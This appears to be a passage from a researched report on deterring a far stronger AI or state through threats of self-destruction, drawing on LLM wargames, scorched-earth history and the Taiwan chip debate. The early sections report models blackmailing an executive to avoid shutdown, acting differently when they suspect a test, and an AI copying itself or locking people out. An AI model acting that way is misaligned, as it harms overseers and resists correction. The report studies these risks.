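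GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline, and it won six of those eight games. In one of them, Claude was close to victory with one turn left. Claude had noticed that GPT-5.2 had failed to follow through on a nuclear threat, and judged that its opponent's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won. It won because the rules awarded it enough territory for escalating further, not because Claude had decided to give in.

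Still, the episode illustrates how deterrence can fail for a weak party with nothing left to lose. The party may be willing to carry out its threat, but if it has been cautious until then, the stronger side may not believe the threat until too late.

### Playing a leader and having goals

In these games, Payne cast the model on one side as a young, Harvard-educated president who worried about looking weak, and the model on the other as a dramatic party leader who had staked his reputation on challenging the established order. The instructions in some games included a warning that the opportunity to act might not return. A model that refused every concession may just have been playing a Cold War leader well.

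Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same roles, so the roles can't explain everything. But models can differ in how they play a role, and this tells us little about whether they have the character's goals themselves. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) raises a related doubt, because all of Payne's games were in English and cultural associations in another language might make the same models more restrained.

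The agent in this report's question would have goals outside the game. It would want turbine blades, so it would care whether the factory burned, and it could be much better than these models at judging whether the owner would really burn it. It might also ignore threats as a policy, for reasons unrelated to a leader's pride. Payne's two superpowers were also fairly evenly matched, one with the larger army and the other with more nuclear weapons. His results are better evidence of how models like today's might advise a government in a crisis than of how a vastly superior AI would respond to a threat from people.

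### Could a threat provoke an AI to act first?

A threat can also give its target a reason to strike first, as the saboteurs did for the neighbor. In one of Payne's scenarios, each side had reason to fear that the other would strike first. In one game of this scenario, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, the only time in the tournament that a model did so deliberately. In another, Claude recognized that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. Two games are too few to show which response is more typical.

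*Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, tested how 16 models from several companies responded to threats against themselves. Each model handled email at a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Many models tried to blackmail him. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. For some models, a threat of replacement was enough to prompt blackmail, even when the replacement would pursue the same goals.

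This is evidence that a model may act against people who plan to shut it down, but it isn't a test of deterrence. The executive was going to replace the model whether it behaved well or badly, so it had nothing to gain from restraint. The factory owner's threat is different because her neighbor can avoid the explosion by staying at home. People who want to deter an AI would have to make clear that it, too, can avoid the harm by holding back. If they threatened to burn its power stations in response to an attack, but also talked about shutting it down as soon as they could, it would have much the same reason to act first as the models in the test.

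The model was also the weaker party, which is the reverse of the case that matters here. Blackmail was one of its few options. A vastly superior AI in the same position would not need to bargain with the executive, since it could copy itself elsewhere or lock him out.

The fictional setting also makes the results harder to interpret. In a version where Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was being tested. Claude models released since late 2025 have almost never attempted blackmail in Anthropic's versions of these scenarios. Better training is probably part of the reason. But the scenario is now famous, and a model that recognizes the scenario has reason to behave well, even if it would act differently with an executive it believed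 was real.

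## Scorched-earth campaigns in war

Students who destroyed their earnings in the power-to-take game lost a few dollars, but peoples facing an invading army have burned their own food and houses knowing that some of them might starve. Four campaigns show what this achieved: the nomadic Scythians against King Darius of Persia around 512 BC, the Gauls against Julius Caesar in 52 BC, Portugal and its British allies against the French in 1810–11, and Russia against Napoleon in 1812.

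| Campaign | What the defenders destroyed | Warning to the invader | How it ended | What it cost the defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scythia | Wells and pasture | None from the Scythians | Darius ran short of food and retreated | Grazing land, their own and their neighbors' |
| Gaul | Over 20 towns in a day, and many barns | None | Caesar won | Their independence, and most of the people of Avaricum |
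| Portugal | Food stocks, crops and mills | None | Hunger drove the French out after five months | Perhaps one person in eight in one badly hit diocese |
| Russia | Crops, stores and probably much of Moscow | A general one | Napoleon retreated and lost most of his army | At least 150,000 soldiers, and uncounted civilians |

All four invasions went ahead, but in three cases nobody had threatened the invader with burned land. According to Herodotus (*Histories*, book 4), the Scythians chose their plan after Darius had brought his army into Europe. His brother had urged him not to go because the Scythians were so hard to deal with, but this was not a threat from the Scythians. Vercingetorix, who led the Gauls, proposed burning only after a series of defeats. Wellington, the British commander in Portugal, planned a year ahead but kept his fortifications secret, and the French learned of them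 only when they arrived (Dores Costa, 2010, *Conflictos entre Wellington y los gobernadores de Portugal*).

In 1811 Tsar Alexander I warned the departing French ambassador, Armand de Caulaincourt, that he would sooner retreat to Kamchatka than sign a peace in his conquered capital, and that the Russian winter would fight for him. Caulaincourt recalls in his memoirs that he passed this on to Napoleon, who thought that one good battle would bring Alexander to terms. The threat was rather vague, since Alexander spoke mainly of retreating and holding out. But Germany still invaded in 1941, even though the failure of Napoleon's campaign was well known by then.

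### Making the invasion cost more

The defenders mostly destroyed things the invader needed for the campaign, not what he hoped to gain from it. Darius wanted to avenge an earlier Scythian invasion and make the Scythians submit. Caesar was putting down a revolt. Napoleon wanted British troops out of Portugal and an end to Russia's trade with Britain. Burning hay made these wars harder to fight but left the prize largely intact. In the deterrence inequality, it raises $k$, the cost of the fighting, and has little effect on $L$.

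In principle this could protect the factory owner. If the factory is worth 100 to her neighbor and peace is worth 20, an invasion that costs at least 80 isn't worthwhile, and she doesn't need to blow anything up. But the neighbor's army is only two days away, and soldiers can carry two days' food, so they wouldn't need to find any along the way.

Starving an army takes time and is easier in some seasons than in others. In Caesar's account, which the history website Livius reproduces in *Caesar on the Siege of Bourges*, Vercingetorix told the Gauls that the season favored them. It was too early in the year to cut grass, so the Romans had to send small parties to distant barns for fodder, and the Gallic cavalry could pick them off every day. If the Gauls burned the barns, the Romans would have to starve or go dangerously far from camp, while local tribes would keep the Gauls supplied. The plan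 came close to working. Caesar's men went several days without grain, living on cattle from distant villages, and he offered to abandon the siege, but they begged him to continue.

In Russia the distances were much greater. Napoleon's army crossed the Neman River in June 1812, about 900 kilometers from Moscow. Historians' estimates of its size range from about 400,000 to more than 600,000, partly because some include later reinforcements. Napoleon had stockpiled food, but his wagons couldn't keep up on the bad roads, and thousands of horses died in the first weeks. Charles Joseph Minard's 1869 chart of the campaign shows 422,000 men crossing the river, 100,000 reaching Moscow and 10,000 coming back. Other estimates, which include the troops on the flanks, put the number of survivors at around 100,000. Napoleon had left some of the men who didn't reach Moscow behind to guard his route, but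 he had lost a large part of his army to hunger, disease and desertion before the first snow.

Napoleon waited five weeks in Moscow for a peace offer that never came, and left in October. A battle at Maloyaroslavets turned him away from the richer country to the south, so he had to go home along a road that both armies had already stripped of supplies. Historians disagree about how much of the earlier Russian retreat was planned and how much was an outnumbered army avoiding a battle it expected to lose. The retreat was so unpopular that Alexander replaced the general in charge.

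In Portugal, destruction was only part of the defense. Marshal André Masséna invaded in 1810 with about 65,000 men. In *History of the Peninsular War* (1908), Charles Oman describes three parts of Wellington's plan: stripping the country, calling out the population to harass the French, and building the Lines of Torres Vedras, a belt of forts north of Lisbon. The forts kept Masséna in the stripped countryside while Lisbon received food by sea. Even so, the French lasted from October to March, partly on grain that peasants had hidden instead of destroying. Masséna lost perhaps 21,000 men to hunger and disease before lack of food forced him to retreat.

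In all four campaigns the defenders also had an army. Gallic and Scythian horsemen attacked foragers. Hostile country people disrupted French communications so badly that Napoleon got much of his news of Masséna from English newspapers. Wellington had about 52,000 troops against Masséna at Bussaco, and Russia was a great power. These defenders were weaker than their invaders, or at least afraid to meet them in open battle, but most weren't *far* weaker. A party that could burn barns but couldn't threaten a supply wagon would probably have done worse. Burning barns would also do little against an attacker that brought all its supplies.

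Destruction can also hinder the defenders. When Darius retreated, the Scythians rode out to catch him. Their horses needed grass and water, so they searched the parts of the country where they had left some. They missed Darius because he went back the way he had come, through the land they had ruined.

### The town the Gauls spared

The Bituriges, the tribe in Caesar's path, burned more than twenty of their own towns in one day. The Gallic leaders then debated whether to burn Avaricum, the modern Bourges. The Bituriges begged the other Gauls not to make them burn perhaps the most beautiful town in Gaul. They also argued that they could easily defend it, because a river and a marsh almost surrounded it. Vercingetorix at first opposed sparing the town, but the others took pity on the Bituriges and he gave way.

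Caesar wanted this town more than the ones that had burned. He writes in his *Gallic War* that it was the largest and best fortified in the tribe's territory, in very fertile country, and that he expected its capture to bring the whole tribe under his control. His soldiers built a siege ramp in 25 days and stormed the wall during a rainstorm. By his count, which nobody can check, barely 800 of the about 40,000 people in the town reached Vercingetorix alive. Caesar's hungry army found plenty of grain there and rested for several days.

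People are most reluctant to destroy what they value most, and invaders often value the same things. That is probably why the Gauls made their exception at Avaricum, where it hurt them most. In the earlier calculations, a threat to destroy only the prize had to be more certain when the prize was more valuable, but Avaricum suggests that such threats become less certain in practice as the prize's value rises.

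The marsh made the town look defensible, so the Gauls could make the mistake of sparing it without admitting that they were putting its beauty ahead of winning the war. A government deciding whether to destroy its best power station will probably also hear from someone who is sure that the army can hold it.

People whom a plan would sacrifice have good reason to sabotage it. Near the end of the siege of Avaricum, the men of the town decided to slip away at night to Vercingetorix's camp, leaving their wives and children behind. The women begged them to stay. When that failed, they shouted to the Romans to reveal the plan, and the men had to abandon it.

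The disaster raised Vercingetorix's standing because he had wanted to burn the town. But later that year Caesar besieged him at Alesia and took it, leaving only mopping-up operations, according to Livius' *Caesar on the Siege of Alesia*.

Defenders sometimes give up their greatest city. Fire destroyed most of Moscow in the days after Napoleon entered it in September 1812, when most of the inhabitants had already left. The governor, Fyodor Rostopchin, had sent the fire engines away and probably ordered some of the fires, though historians disagree about how much of the damage came from careless looters. By contrast, France considered guerrilla warfare after its defeat at Sedan in 1870 but surrendered when faced with the loss of Paris, according to *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001).

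### A people with no towns

Unlike the Gauls, who argued over whether to burn Avaricum, the Scythians had no towns to lose when Darius invaded. After a long pursuit, Darius sent their king, Idanthyrsus, a message telling him to fight if he thought he was strong enough, and otherwise to submit. In A. D. Godley's translation of Herodotus, Idanthyrsus replies, "We Scythians have no towns or cultivated land", and explains that they therefore have no reason to hurry into battle. He also says he isn't running away, only doing what he does in peacetime. Scythian families lived in wagons, which had already been sent north with most of the cattle.

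The Scythians lost so little by retreating that Darius had no reason to doubt they would keep doing it. The factory owner would be more convincing if she could move her factory. But Idanthyrsus named one exception, the graves of his people's ancestors. He said that if the Persians found the graves and tried to destroy them, they would learn whether the Scythians would fight. The Scythians couldn't take the graves with them, so they were wise to keep the location secret.

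Having little to capture makes a people hard to coerce, but it didn't keep Darius away, because he wanted revenge and submission. The Scythians also deliberately led the Persians through the lands of neighbors who had refused to help them, and several of those peoples fled north. The Agathyrsi sent an army to their border and warned the Scythians not to cross it, so the Scythians went elsewhere.

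Much of this may be legend. Herodotus gives Darius 700,000 men and 600 ships. Tuplin, in *Revisiting Dareios' Scythian Expedition*, calls the number of ships a fantasy and notes that nearly everyone disbelieves the long chase across what is now southern Ukraine. The Persians may never have gone far beyond the Danube. Tuplin also thinks readers often miss that the Scythians in the story are trying to destroy Darius's army. At one point they leave cattle for the Persians to capture, to encourage them to stay longer and suffer more. Anyone trying to deter an invasion would instead want the invader to see early that there was nothing to gain. Unlike peoples who escaped a state for good, these Scythians meant to come back and fight.

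### Who goes hungry

Denying food to an invader usually denies it to the local people too. After the French left Portugal, parish priests in the diocese of Coimbra, which had roughly 285,000 people, reported 2,969 murders. The resulting account, which Dores Costa cites, supposed that disease had killed more than 35,000 others. Nobody can say how many of them would have lived if Wellington had not ordered the country stripped, because the French were also looting it. Carrasco notes in *As Invasões Francesas* that very few studies have analyzed the invasions' effects on Portuguese society.

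Some of Portugal's governors opposed the plan, most prominently Principal Sousa, whose brother was the most influential minister at the royal court in Brazil. Wellington blamed Sousa for all his difficulties, but Dores Costa thinks they arose because Britain's military aims came before the needs of Portugal's own government. Ordinary Portuguese wanted the army to stop the French at the border, before they reached anyone's farm.

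This resembles the factory owner's option of giving the detonator to someone who cares less about the factory. Wellington needed Lisbon's harbor, but he had no land of his own near Coimbra, and his army could leave by sea if the defense failed. That probably made him more willing to order the destruction than the governors would have been, but it also meant that the people who were harmed by it had little say.

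A government can be just as remote from its own citizens. In June 1938 Chinese Nationalist troops broke the dikes of the Yellow River at Huayuankou to stop an advancing Japanese army. They kept the plan secret, so most people downstream had little or no warning, and the government then blamed the flood on Japanese bombing. The flood delayed the Japanese and temporarily kept them out of the railway junction at Zhengzhou, but they took another route and captured Wuhan, their main objective, that October.

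The water spread over parts of three provinces and drove several million people from their homes. Estimates of the death toll range from about 400,000 to 900,000, and most of those people died of hunger and disease in the years that followed. Japanese losses were tiny by comparison. Engineers didn't return the river to its old course until 1947.

The plan couldn't have deterred anyone because the Chinese government kept it secret. Even if China had threatened beforehand to flood its own farmland to gain a few months, Japanese leaders might have wrongly dismissed the threat as a bluff.

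### How often do the weak win?

Arreguín-Toft studied unequal wars more generally. He multiplied each side's armed forces by its population, then halved the stronger side's total because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. He kept the wars in which the stronger side still had at least five times the weaker side's total. This left 173 wars between 1800 and 1998, and the weaker side won nearly 30 percent. In a later book, he extended the count to 200 wars and found that the weaker side's share of victories rose from 11.8 percent in 1800–49 to 51.2 percent in 1950–99.

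Arreguín-Toft's explanation depends on how the two sides fight. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army. An indirect strategy tries to break the enemy's will, as guerrillas do when they avoid battle and wear an occupier down. Attackers can also use indirect strategies, such as bombing cities or killing civilians. The stronger side won 76 percent of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63 percent of the time when they used opposite kinds. Wars of opposite strategies also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years rather than 2.7. He thinks strong states lose because of this delay, since their leaders have promised a quick victory and the public or rival politicians lose patience. The United States lost in Vietnam although by his measure it and its allies were about 53 times as strong as North Vietnam.

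Arreguín-Toft's 63 percent rests on only about 22 wars in which the two sides used opposite strategies, according to the sum of his figures for each period. The weaker side won about 14 of these, and some 35 others in which both sides fought the same way. Opposite strategies also explain little of the rise over time in how often the weaker side won. Their share of wars grew from 6 to 22 percent, so if they raised the weaker side's chance of winning by 39 percentage points, they account for about 6 points of a 39-point rise. Arreguín-Toft also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, which is reasonable for judging whether conquest was worthwhile, but not whether the weaker side survived in good shape.

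Scorched earth falls between his categories because it avoids battle, as guerrillas do, but attacks the invading army's ability to fight. His list of wars doesn't include Portugal in 1810 or Russia in 1812.

Arreguín-Toft's most important point for a far weaker party is that indirect defense depends on the attacker's restraint. Guerrillas can't protect their farms and families, and must leave them in the enemy's hands. In March 1900 the Boer commanders in South Africa were closely divided over whether to surrender to Britain, and their faith in British civility decided the matter in favor of fighting on. The British put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. In the Caucasus, Russian troops overcame the fighters hiding in Chechnya's forests by cutting down the trees. If the attacker's purpose is to destroy the weaker side's people, Arreguín-Toft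 writes, guerrilla warfare can bring that side more harm than it can bear.

He adds that brutality tends to backfire on a conqueror who wants lasting political control. France used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957 but gave up Algeria within a few years. This backlash helps the weaker party only if the conqueror wants to govern people. An AI that wanted their land and electricity wouldn't need their cooperation, and it might not have voters who could lose patience with a long war.

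The record of wars is also selective. People remember 1812 partly because Napoleon lost, while villages that burned their grain and fell anyway are harder to find in history books. Arreguín-Toft's data include only conflicts with an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. They therefore leave out cases where a strong state decided that its neighbor wasn't worth the trouble and stayed at home, which makes weak states look less successful than they are. They also leave out cases where the neighbor surrendered without a fight, which makes weak states look more successful, and nobody knows which group is larger.

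## Demolition threats made before an invasion

Most defenders who burned their land in earlier wars gave no warning, so those wars can't show whether a warning would have deterred the invader. Three cases come closer to testing this. In 1940 Switzerland let it be known that it would blow up its Alpine railway tunnels if Germany invaded, and Germany never did. Iraq wired Kuwait's oil wells with explosives in 1990, and an American-led coalition attacked anyway. Since 2021 strategists have debated whether Taiwan should threaten to wreck its computer-chip plants to deter a Chinese invasion.

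### Switzerland's tunnels

After France fell in June 1940, Germany and Italy controlled nearly all the land around Switzerland. On June 25 the German army began planning an invasion, known as Operation Tannenbaum, and kept redrafting the plans until autumn. The Swiss could not have won. *Neutral Switzerland, Summer 1940* (Farquet 2022) reports that in six of the eight German plans, the planners judged that between 9 and 11.5 divisions would be enough. In July Switzerland cut its army from 450,000 men to about 150,000 and began concentrating them in an Alpine stronghold, the *réduit*. If Germany had invaded, the Swiss army would have given up most of the country, including the main cities.

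Germany valued the rail routes through the Swiss Alps, which carried German coal to Italy. They carried more than three times as much in 1941 as in 1939. If the Swiss had blown up the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels, only the Brenner route through Austria would have remained for that traffic. Swiss leaders repeatedly exploited this in 1940. In August the French envoy in Bern, Robert Coulondre, wrote that the Swiss were determined to destroy the tunnels if Germany attacked and that Germany couldn't ignore this. A few weeks later Ernst von Weizsäcker, the top civil servant in the German foreign ministry, argued against an invasion in a letter to his minister, partly on the grounds that the Swiss would probably blow up the tunnels.

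Farquet thinks Germany had stronger reasons to stay out than the threat to the tunnels, which makes this a weaker example of deterrence than it appears. He puts German strategy and the terrain first. Switzerland was a poor route into France, and once France had surrendered, Hitler needed his troops against Britain and then the Soviet Union. Italy comes second, because Mussolini's government preferred to keep a buffer between itself and Germany. Farquet ranks the tunnels third, although he considers them Switzerland's best bargaining asset. He gives almost no weight to Swiss banks, and he says the German army thought it could easily crush the *réduit* by besieging it.

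The threat was also weaker than it sounded, because the Swiss didn't complete their demolition scheme until 1942, well after the danger had peaked. By the time of an undated wartime assessment on History Commons, the plans were good enough that Germany had to expect them to work even against a surprise attack by paratroopers. But in the summer of 1940, Germany might have captured the tunnels intact.

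Other historians take the danger of invasion more seriously. Swissinfo's *Fall of France saved Switzerland from Nazi invasion* describes the work of the German historian Stefan Schäfer, who believes that Germany would have attacked through Switzerland to reach southern France if the French had fought on. He gives the armistice much of the credit for Switzerland's escape from invasion. The Swiss Federal Archives' *Memories of active service and réduit* says that experts still disagree about whether Germany meant to attack and why it didn't.

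### Why the trains mattered

Germany could already use the tunnels, so conquering Switzerland would have done little to improve its transport, while losing the tunnels would have hurt it. In the deterrence inequality, the Swiss had made $B$, the gain from restraint, large compared with the prize.

If the factory owner sold her blades so cheaply that peace was worth 90 to her neighbor instead of 20, invading would bring the neighbor only 5 more than peace. A 5 percent chance of losing the factory, instead of a 75 percent chance, would then be enough to deter it. So a threat that the neighbor mostly disbelieves can work if peace is almost as good as conquest. This may be why Weizsäcker could take an unfinished demolition scheme seriously.

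The arrangement protected Switzerland only while the trains kept running. In late June 1940 the head of the German trade delegation threatened war if the Swiss blocked transit. If the Swiss had closed the tunnels to show their resolve, Germany would have lost its reason for restraint and gained a motive to invade.

Switzerland made other concessions too. In an agreement of August 9, it accepted close German supervision of its foreign trade, stopped exporting arms to Britain and gave Germany a credit of 124 million francs. These concessions may not explain why Switzerland stayed independent, because they didn't stop Germany from planning an invasion. Farquet points out that the German army drafted new invasion plans on August 8 and August 12, just before and just after the signing.

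### Kuwait's oil wells

Iraq conquered Kuwait in August 1990 and soon faced a far stronger coalition. Its troops placed explosives on Kuwait's oil wells, and in September its leaders threatened to strike oilfields across the Middle East if United Nations sanctions strangled Iraq. King Hussein of Jordan warned an international conference that autumn that burning oil could cause an environmental disaster.

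The coalition's leaders knew that Iraq might destroy Kuwait's oil installations. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would face terrible consequences if it did. The coalition began bombing on January 17 and sent in its ground troops on February 24. Iraqi soldiers set fire to more than 600 wells, most of them in the last days of the war, and firefighters didn't put out the last fire until November.

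Iraq was plainly able and willing to burn the wells, but the threat failed, mainly because the coalition had little to gain from restraint. Police would be in the same position if a burglar occupied the turbine-blade factory and threatened to burn it if they came in. He would keep the factory if they stayed outside, so they would have no blades to lose. They might still wait if they expected him to leave on his own. Many members of the US Congress did want to give sanctions more time, which might have recovered the wells intact, but Bush doubted that sanctions would get Iraq out.

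Much of what the coalition wanted also didn't depend on working wells. It wanted Iraq's army out of Kuwait and away from Saudi Arabia, and it wanted to show that a country couldn't simply annex its neighbor. Threatening to destroy oil wells is a weak deterrent because most of the oil stays in the ground. Kuwait lost roughly 1 to 1.5 billion barrels to the fires and spills, out of reserves of around 100 billion. Other producers, above all Saudi Arabia, had already replaced most of the missing supply, and by 1993 Kuwait was pumping about as much as before the invasion.

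Iraq may not have meant the explosives mainly as a deterrent. Smoke could hide its troops from aircraft, and Saddam may have wanted to deny Kuwait to its owners. He also never clearly offered to spare the wells if the coalition stayed away. If he wanted revenge or concealment, the fires are weaker evidence about deterrence.

Bush's counter-threat failed as well. A secret directive he signed just before the war made replacing Iraq's leadership an American aim if Iraq destroyed the oilfields. Iraq burned them, and Bush stopped the war with Saddam still in power. A far stronger party may threaten severe retaliation for demolition and then, once the demolition has happened, prefer ending the war to carrying out the threat.

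### The "broken nest"

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) argued that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States fought to defend it. A Chinese analyst had told McKinney and Harris that China's forces aimed to win in 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 hours to respond. McKinney and Harris therefore looked for a way to make a successful conquest unattractive. They quoted Mao Zedong, who told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that Taiwan was "not wantable" at the time because it was full of counter-revolutionaries.

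The plan in "Broken Nest: Deterring China from Invading Taiwan" centers on a threat to destroy TSMC's plants. Chinese production met only 6 percent of the country's demand for chips in 2020, so the paper predicts that the loss would paralyze China's high-tech industries during a war and hurt its economy for years afterward. To make the threat believable, it suggests an automatic mechanism that would go off once an invasion was certain. Taiwan's leaders would announce in advance that they wouldn't let the industry fall into an enemy's hands, and the United States would plan to evacuate the engineers.

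McKinney and Harris call this punishment, but by the definitions used for the turbine-blade factory, much of it is denial. China would lose plants it might have captured, along with chips it was already buying. Some of their other proposals are punishment in the strict sense, such as aiming missiles at chip plants in mainland China or encouraging Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons. They don't think any one of these threats would be enough. They also want Washington to make peace more tolerable for Beijing by stating clearly that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence.

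Sweden, which has been cited as a precedent, threatened to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. Germany didn't invade, but it was buying the ore, and Farquet describes Sweden as an indispensable supplier. As in Switzerland, it's hard to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the trade.

McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, recalls another inspiration, the Chinese science-fiction series that begins with *The Three-Body Problem*. In the series, people hold off an alien invasion by threatening to reveal the location of both worlds to the rest of the universe, which would get both destroyed. The novelist could make his characters believe the threat, but Taiwan would have to convince the Chinese government.

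### Does China want the chips?

Critics of the plan usually begin with Beijing's motives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that China wanted Taiwan before chips existed and would want it just as much if it were a poor farming society. Roger Cliff, a specialist on China's military at the US Army War College, sees some value in the plan but raises a similar problem in a podcast also titled *Broken Nest* (Cliff 2022). He says that formal unification would bring China little material gain because it already trades with and invests in Taiwan almost freely. The value of unification is mostly symbolic. Any leader who achieved it could expect to be remembered as a national hero, and outsiders cannot calculate how much loss such a leader would accept.

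McKinney replies that this is a misunderstanding of deterrence. He says China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years but hasn't invaded because its losses would have outweighed its gains. Chips are now part of that calculation, whatever China's original motive was. He also cites Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist who called in 2022 for China to seize TSMC.

Losing Taiwan's chip plants would count against an invasion whether the invader wants chips or glory. But the threat to destroy them is weaker if the invader's motive has nothing to do with chips, because most of what it wants would survive. A Chinese leader could still claim the island after the plants were destroyed. An AI that wanted the plants for what they produce would gain less from taking the island without them, so it might be easier to deter in this way than a government that wants the island itself.

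Critics also doubt that the loss is large enough to matter. In a reply to McKinney and Harris, summarized by Cliff, Eric Chan of the US Air Force argues that it would be small compared with the damage any war over Taiwan would do to China. Cliff agrees, noting that war would probably stop China's exports to the United States and Japan, which alone were worth over \$600 billion a year, nearly 5 percent of its economy. A government that has decided to invade has already accepted losses on this scale. Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC* adds that Xi Jinping has shown he will bear heavy economic costs to strengthen the Communist Party's control.

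McKinney and Harris do not estimate the cost of the demolition. The best-known figure comes from Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, who said in 2023 that destroying TSMC would cost the global economy \$2 trillion in the first year, according to Taiwan News. That figure includes losses to every country, not just China, and much of the loss would also follow from any war that shut the plants, even if nobody blew them up.

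The plants might be useless to China even if it captured them intact. TSMC's former chairman Mark Liu said that "Nobody can control TSMC by force" because the plants can't run without constant contact with the outside world (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing in the Event of a China War*). The Council on Foreign Relations says they also depend on American machinery and spare parts. McKinney answers that Chinese engineers would probably get the plants working well enough in time, as they did with an older generation of chipmaking machines. The explosives add to deterrence only if Chinese leaders agree with McKinney, since otherwise they wouldn't expect to gain working plants by invading.

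### Who would give the order?

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that deterrence normally threatens the enemy's assets, not one's own. Destroying TSMC could hurt Taiwan more than China, and would deprive Taiwan's forces of chips they need for missiles during the fighting. McKinney and Harris accept that the damage would be great, but reply that a war between the United States and China would harm Taiwan far more.

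Their comparison helps explain why someone might make the threat, but it doesn't show that anyone would carry it out. Once Chinese troops had landed, the choice would be between occupation with or without a chip industry, and most of Taiwan's 23 million people would have to go on living there. Some in China seem to understand how useful this is. yam News' *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026) reports that in August a Beijing account devoted to Taiwan affairs recommended guaranteeing that, after unification, TSMC would keep control of its business and gain access to the mainland's market, and that smaller firms and ordinary people would share in the benefits. Like the factory owner's pension, these guarantees may be unreliable, but they give people something to lose if the industry is destroyed.

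Taiwanese officials have publicly rejected demolition. In October 2022 the head of the National Security Bureau, Chen Ming-tong, denied any plan to destroy the chip plants and evacuate the engineers. He said destroying the plants was unnecessary because foreign suppliers could stop production if China captured them, according to Taiwan News. In May 2023 an American congressman, Seth Moulton, suggested telling China that the United States would blow up TSMC if China invaded. Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, answered that his armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any facility in Taiwan.

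Taiwan has said it would defend the chip plants even against its ally the United States, which seems an obvious candidate to carry out a demolition threat. Chinese state media have exploited the dispute, accusing Washington of planning the "destruction of Taiwan". Americans also disagree about the idea. yam News reports that the defense strategist Elbridge Colby has repeatedly called for disabling or destroying TSMC if China invades, while the former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, who had compared the idea to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in 1940, has since insisted three times that only China would destroy TSMC.

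In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable the machines that print TSMC's most advanced chips. Taiwan's technology minister hinted soon afterward that this could be done over the internet. McKinney welcomed the news. A software command is less likely than explosives to go off by accident, and giving a foreign company and government a say makes it more likely that someone would send it.

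The threat could fail if Taiwan lost its internet connection. Fifteen undersea cables link Taiwan to the internet, and McKinney warns that China could cut them before invading. He recommends better satellite links. A dead man's switch would work even with the cables cut, but a broken cable or a software fault could then trigger it in peacetime and stop most of the world's production of advanced chips. Taiwan's customers would probably object to that risk.

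### A hostage that is moving abroad

TSMC has committed \$165 billion to plants in Arizona, according to the Stimson Center. This leaves less for China to capture and would make the loss of the Taiwanese plants easier for the rest of the world to bear, so a threat to destroy them might become more believable.

Taiwan has long hoped that its chips would give the United States a reason to defend it, an idea known as the "silicon shield". Each chip plant that opens in Arizona weakens that reason. The Stimson Center says that American talk of taking the industry and then abandoning the island deeply unsettles people in Taiwan, though it doesn't consider moving production there misguided.

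American export controls may matter even more. McKinney points out that the less China can buy from Taiwan in peacetime, the less it has to lose in a war. The controls also push China to develop substitutes. If those efforts succeed, destroying TSMC will hurt China less, and if they fail, capturing TSMC will look more attractive. Switzerland was safest while its trains carried German coal, and export controls are gradually ending the equivalent trade between Taiwan and China.

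The argument was still going on in late 2026. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that a Dutch chipmaking machine might do more than aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons to deter a war over Taiwan. In November, Goldstein (2026) warned in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the shield could become a trap for the United States. According to Campbell (2026), in *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield*, Taiwan hopes to deter Beijing with drone swarms as well as advanced chips. Drones have the advantage that Taiwan could use them against an invasion fleet without first ruining itself.

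### Learning from wars that didn't happen

Harris admits in ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion* that it is very hard to observe deterrence working. For example, McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait*, call China's earlier restraint toward Taiwan "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. For decades China could not conquer the island quickly, so its failure to invade is almost no evidence about whether chips deterred it.

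When an attack was unlikely to begin with, its absence is only weak evidence that a threat worked, while an attack would be much stronger evidence that the threat made no difference. Suppose Germany had an 80 percent chance of leaving Switzerland alone if the threat to the tunnels made no difference, and a 95 percent chance if the threat was effective. After learning that Germany never invaded, a historian who initially considered both equally likely should raise the probability that the threat was effective only from 50 to 54 percent. If Germany had invaded, the historian should have lowered it to 20 percent.

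By that standard, Kuwait should be a more informative case than Switzerland. But Iraq was threatening to destroy oil that the coalition had already lost, and a weak party guarding its own property would usually be in a better position. Kuwait is good evidence that a sincere threat can fail, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if peace had given the attacker most of what it wanted.

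We can learn more from records of what the stronger side's officials were thinking than from the outcome alone. For Taiwan, McKinney and Harris have tried to plan for such evidence by listing nine indicators that could prove them wrong, such as whether Chinese commentators remain optimistic about peaceful unification. Weizsäcker's letter shows that at least one senior official in Berlin took the Swiss tunnels into account. But he also gave other reasons for leaving Switzerland alone, and he may have mentioned the tunnels only to strengthen a case he would have made without them.

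## Runaway communities and the states they fled

A weaker party that can't win a war may still be able to leave, as the factory owner's engineers could by ship. *Escapees* are members of the weaker party who leave territory that the stronger party controls or is about to control. The stronger party then has to decide whether to pursue them.

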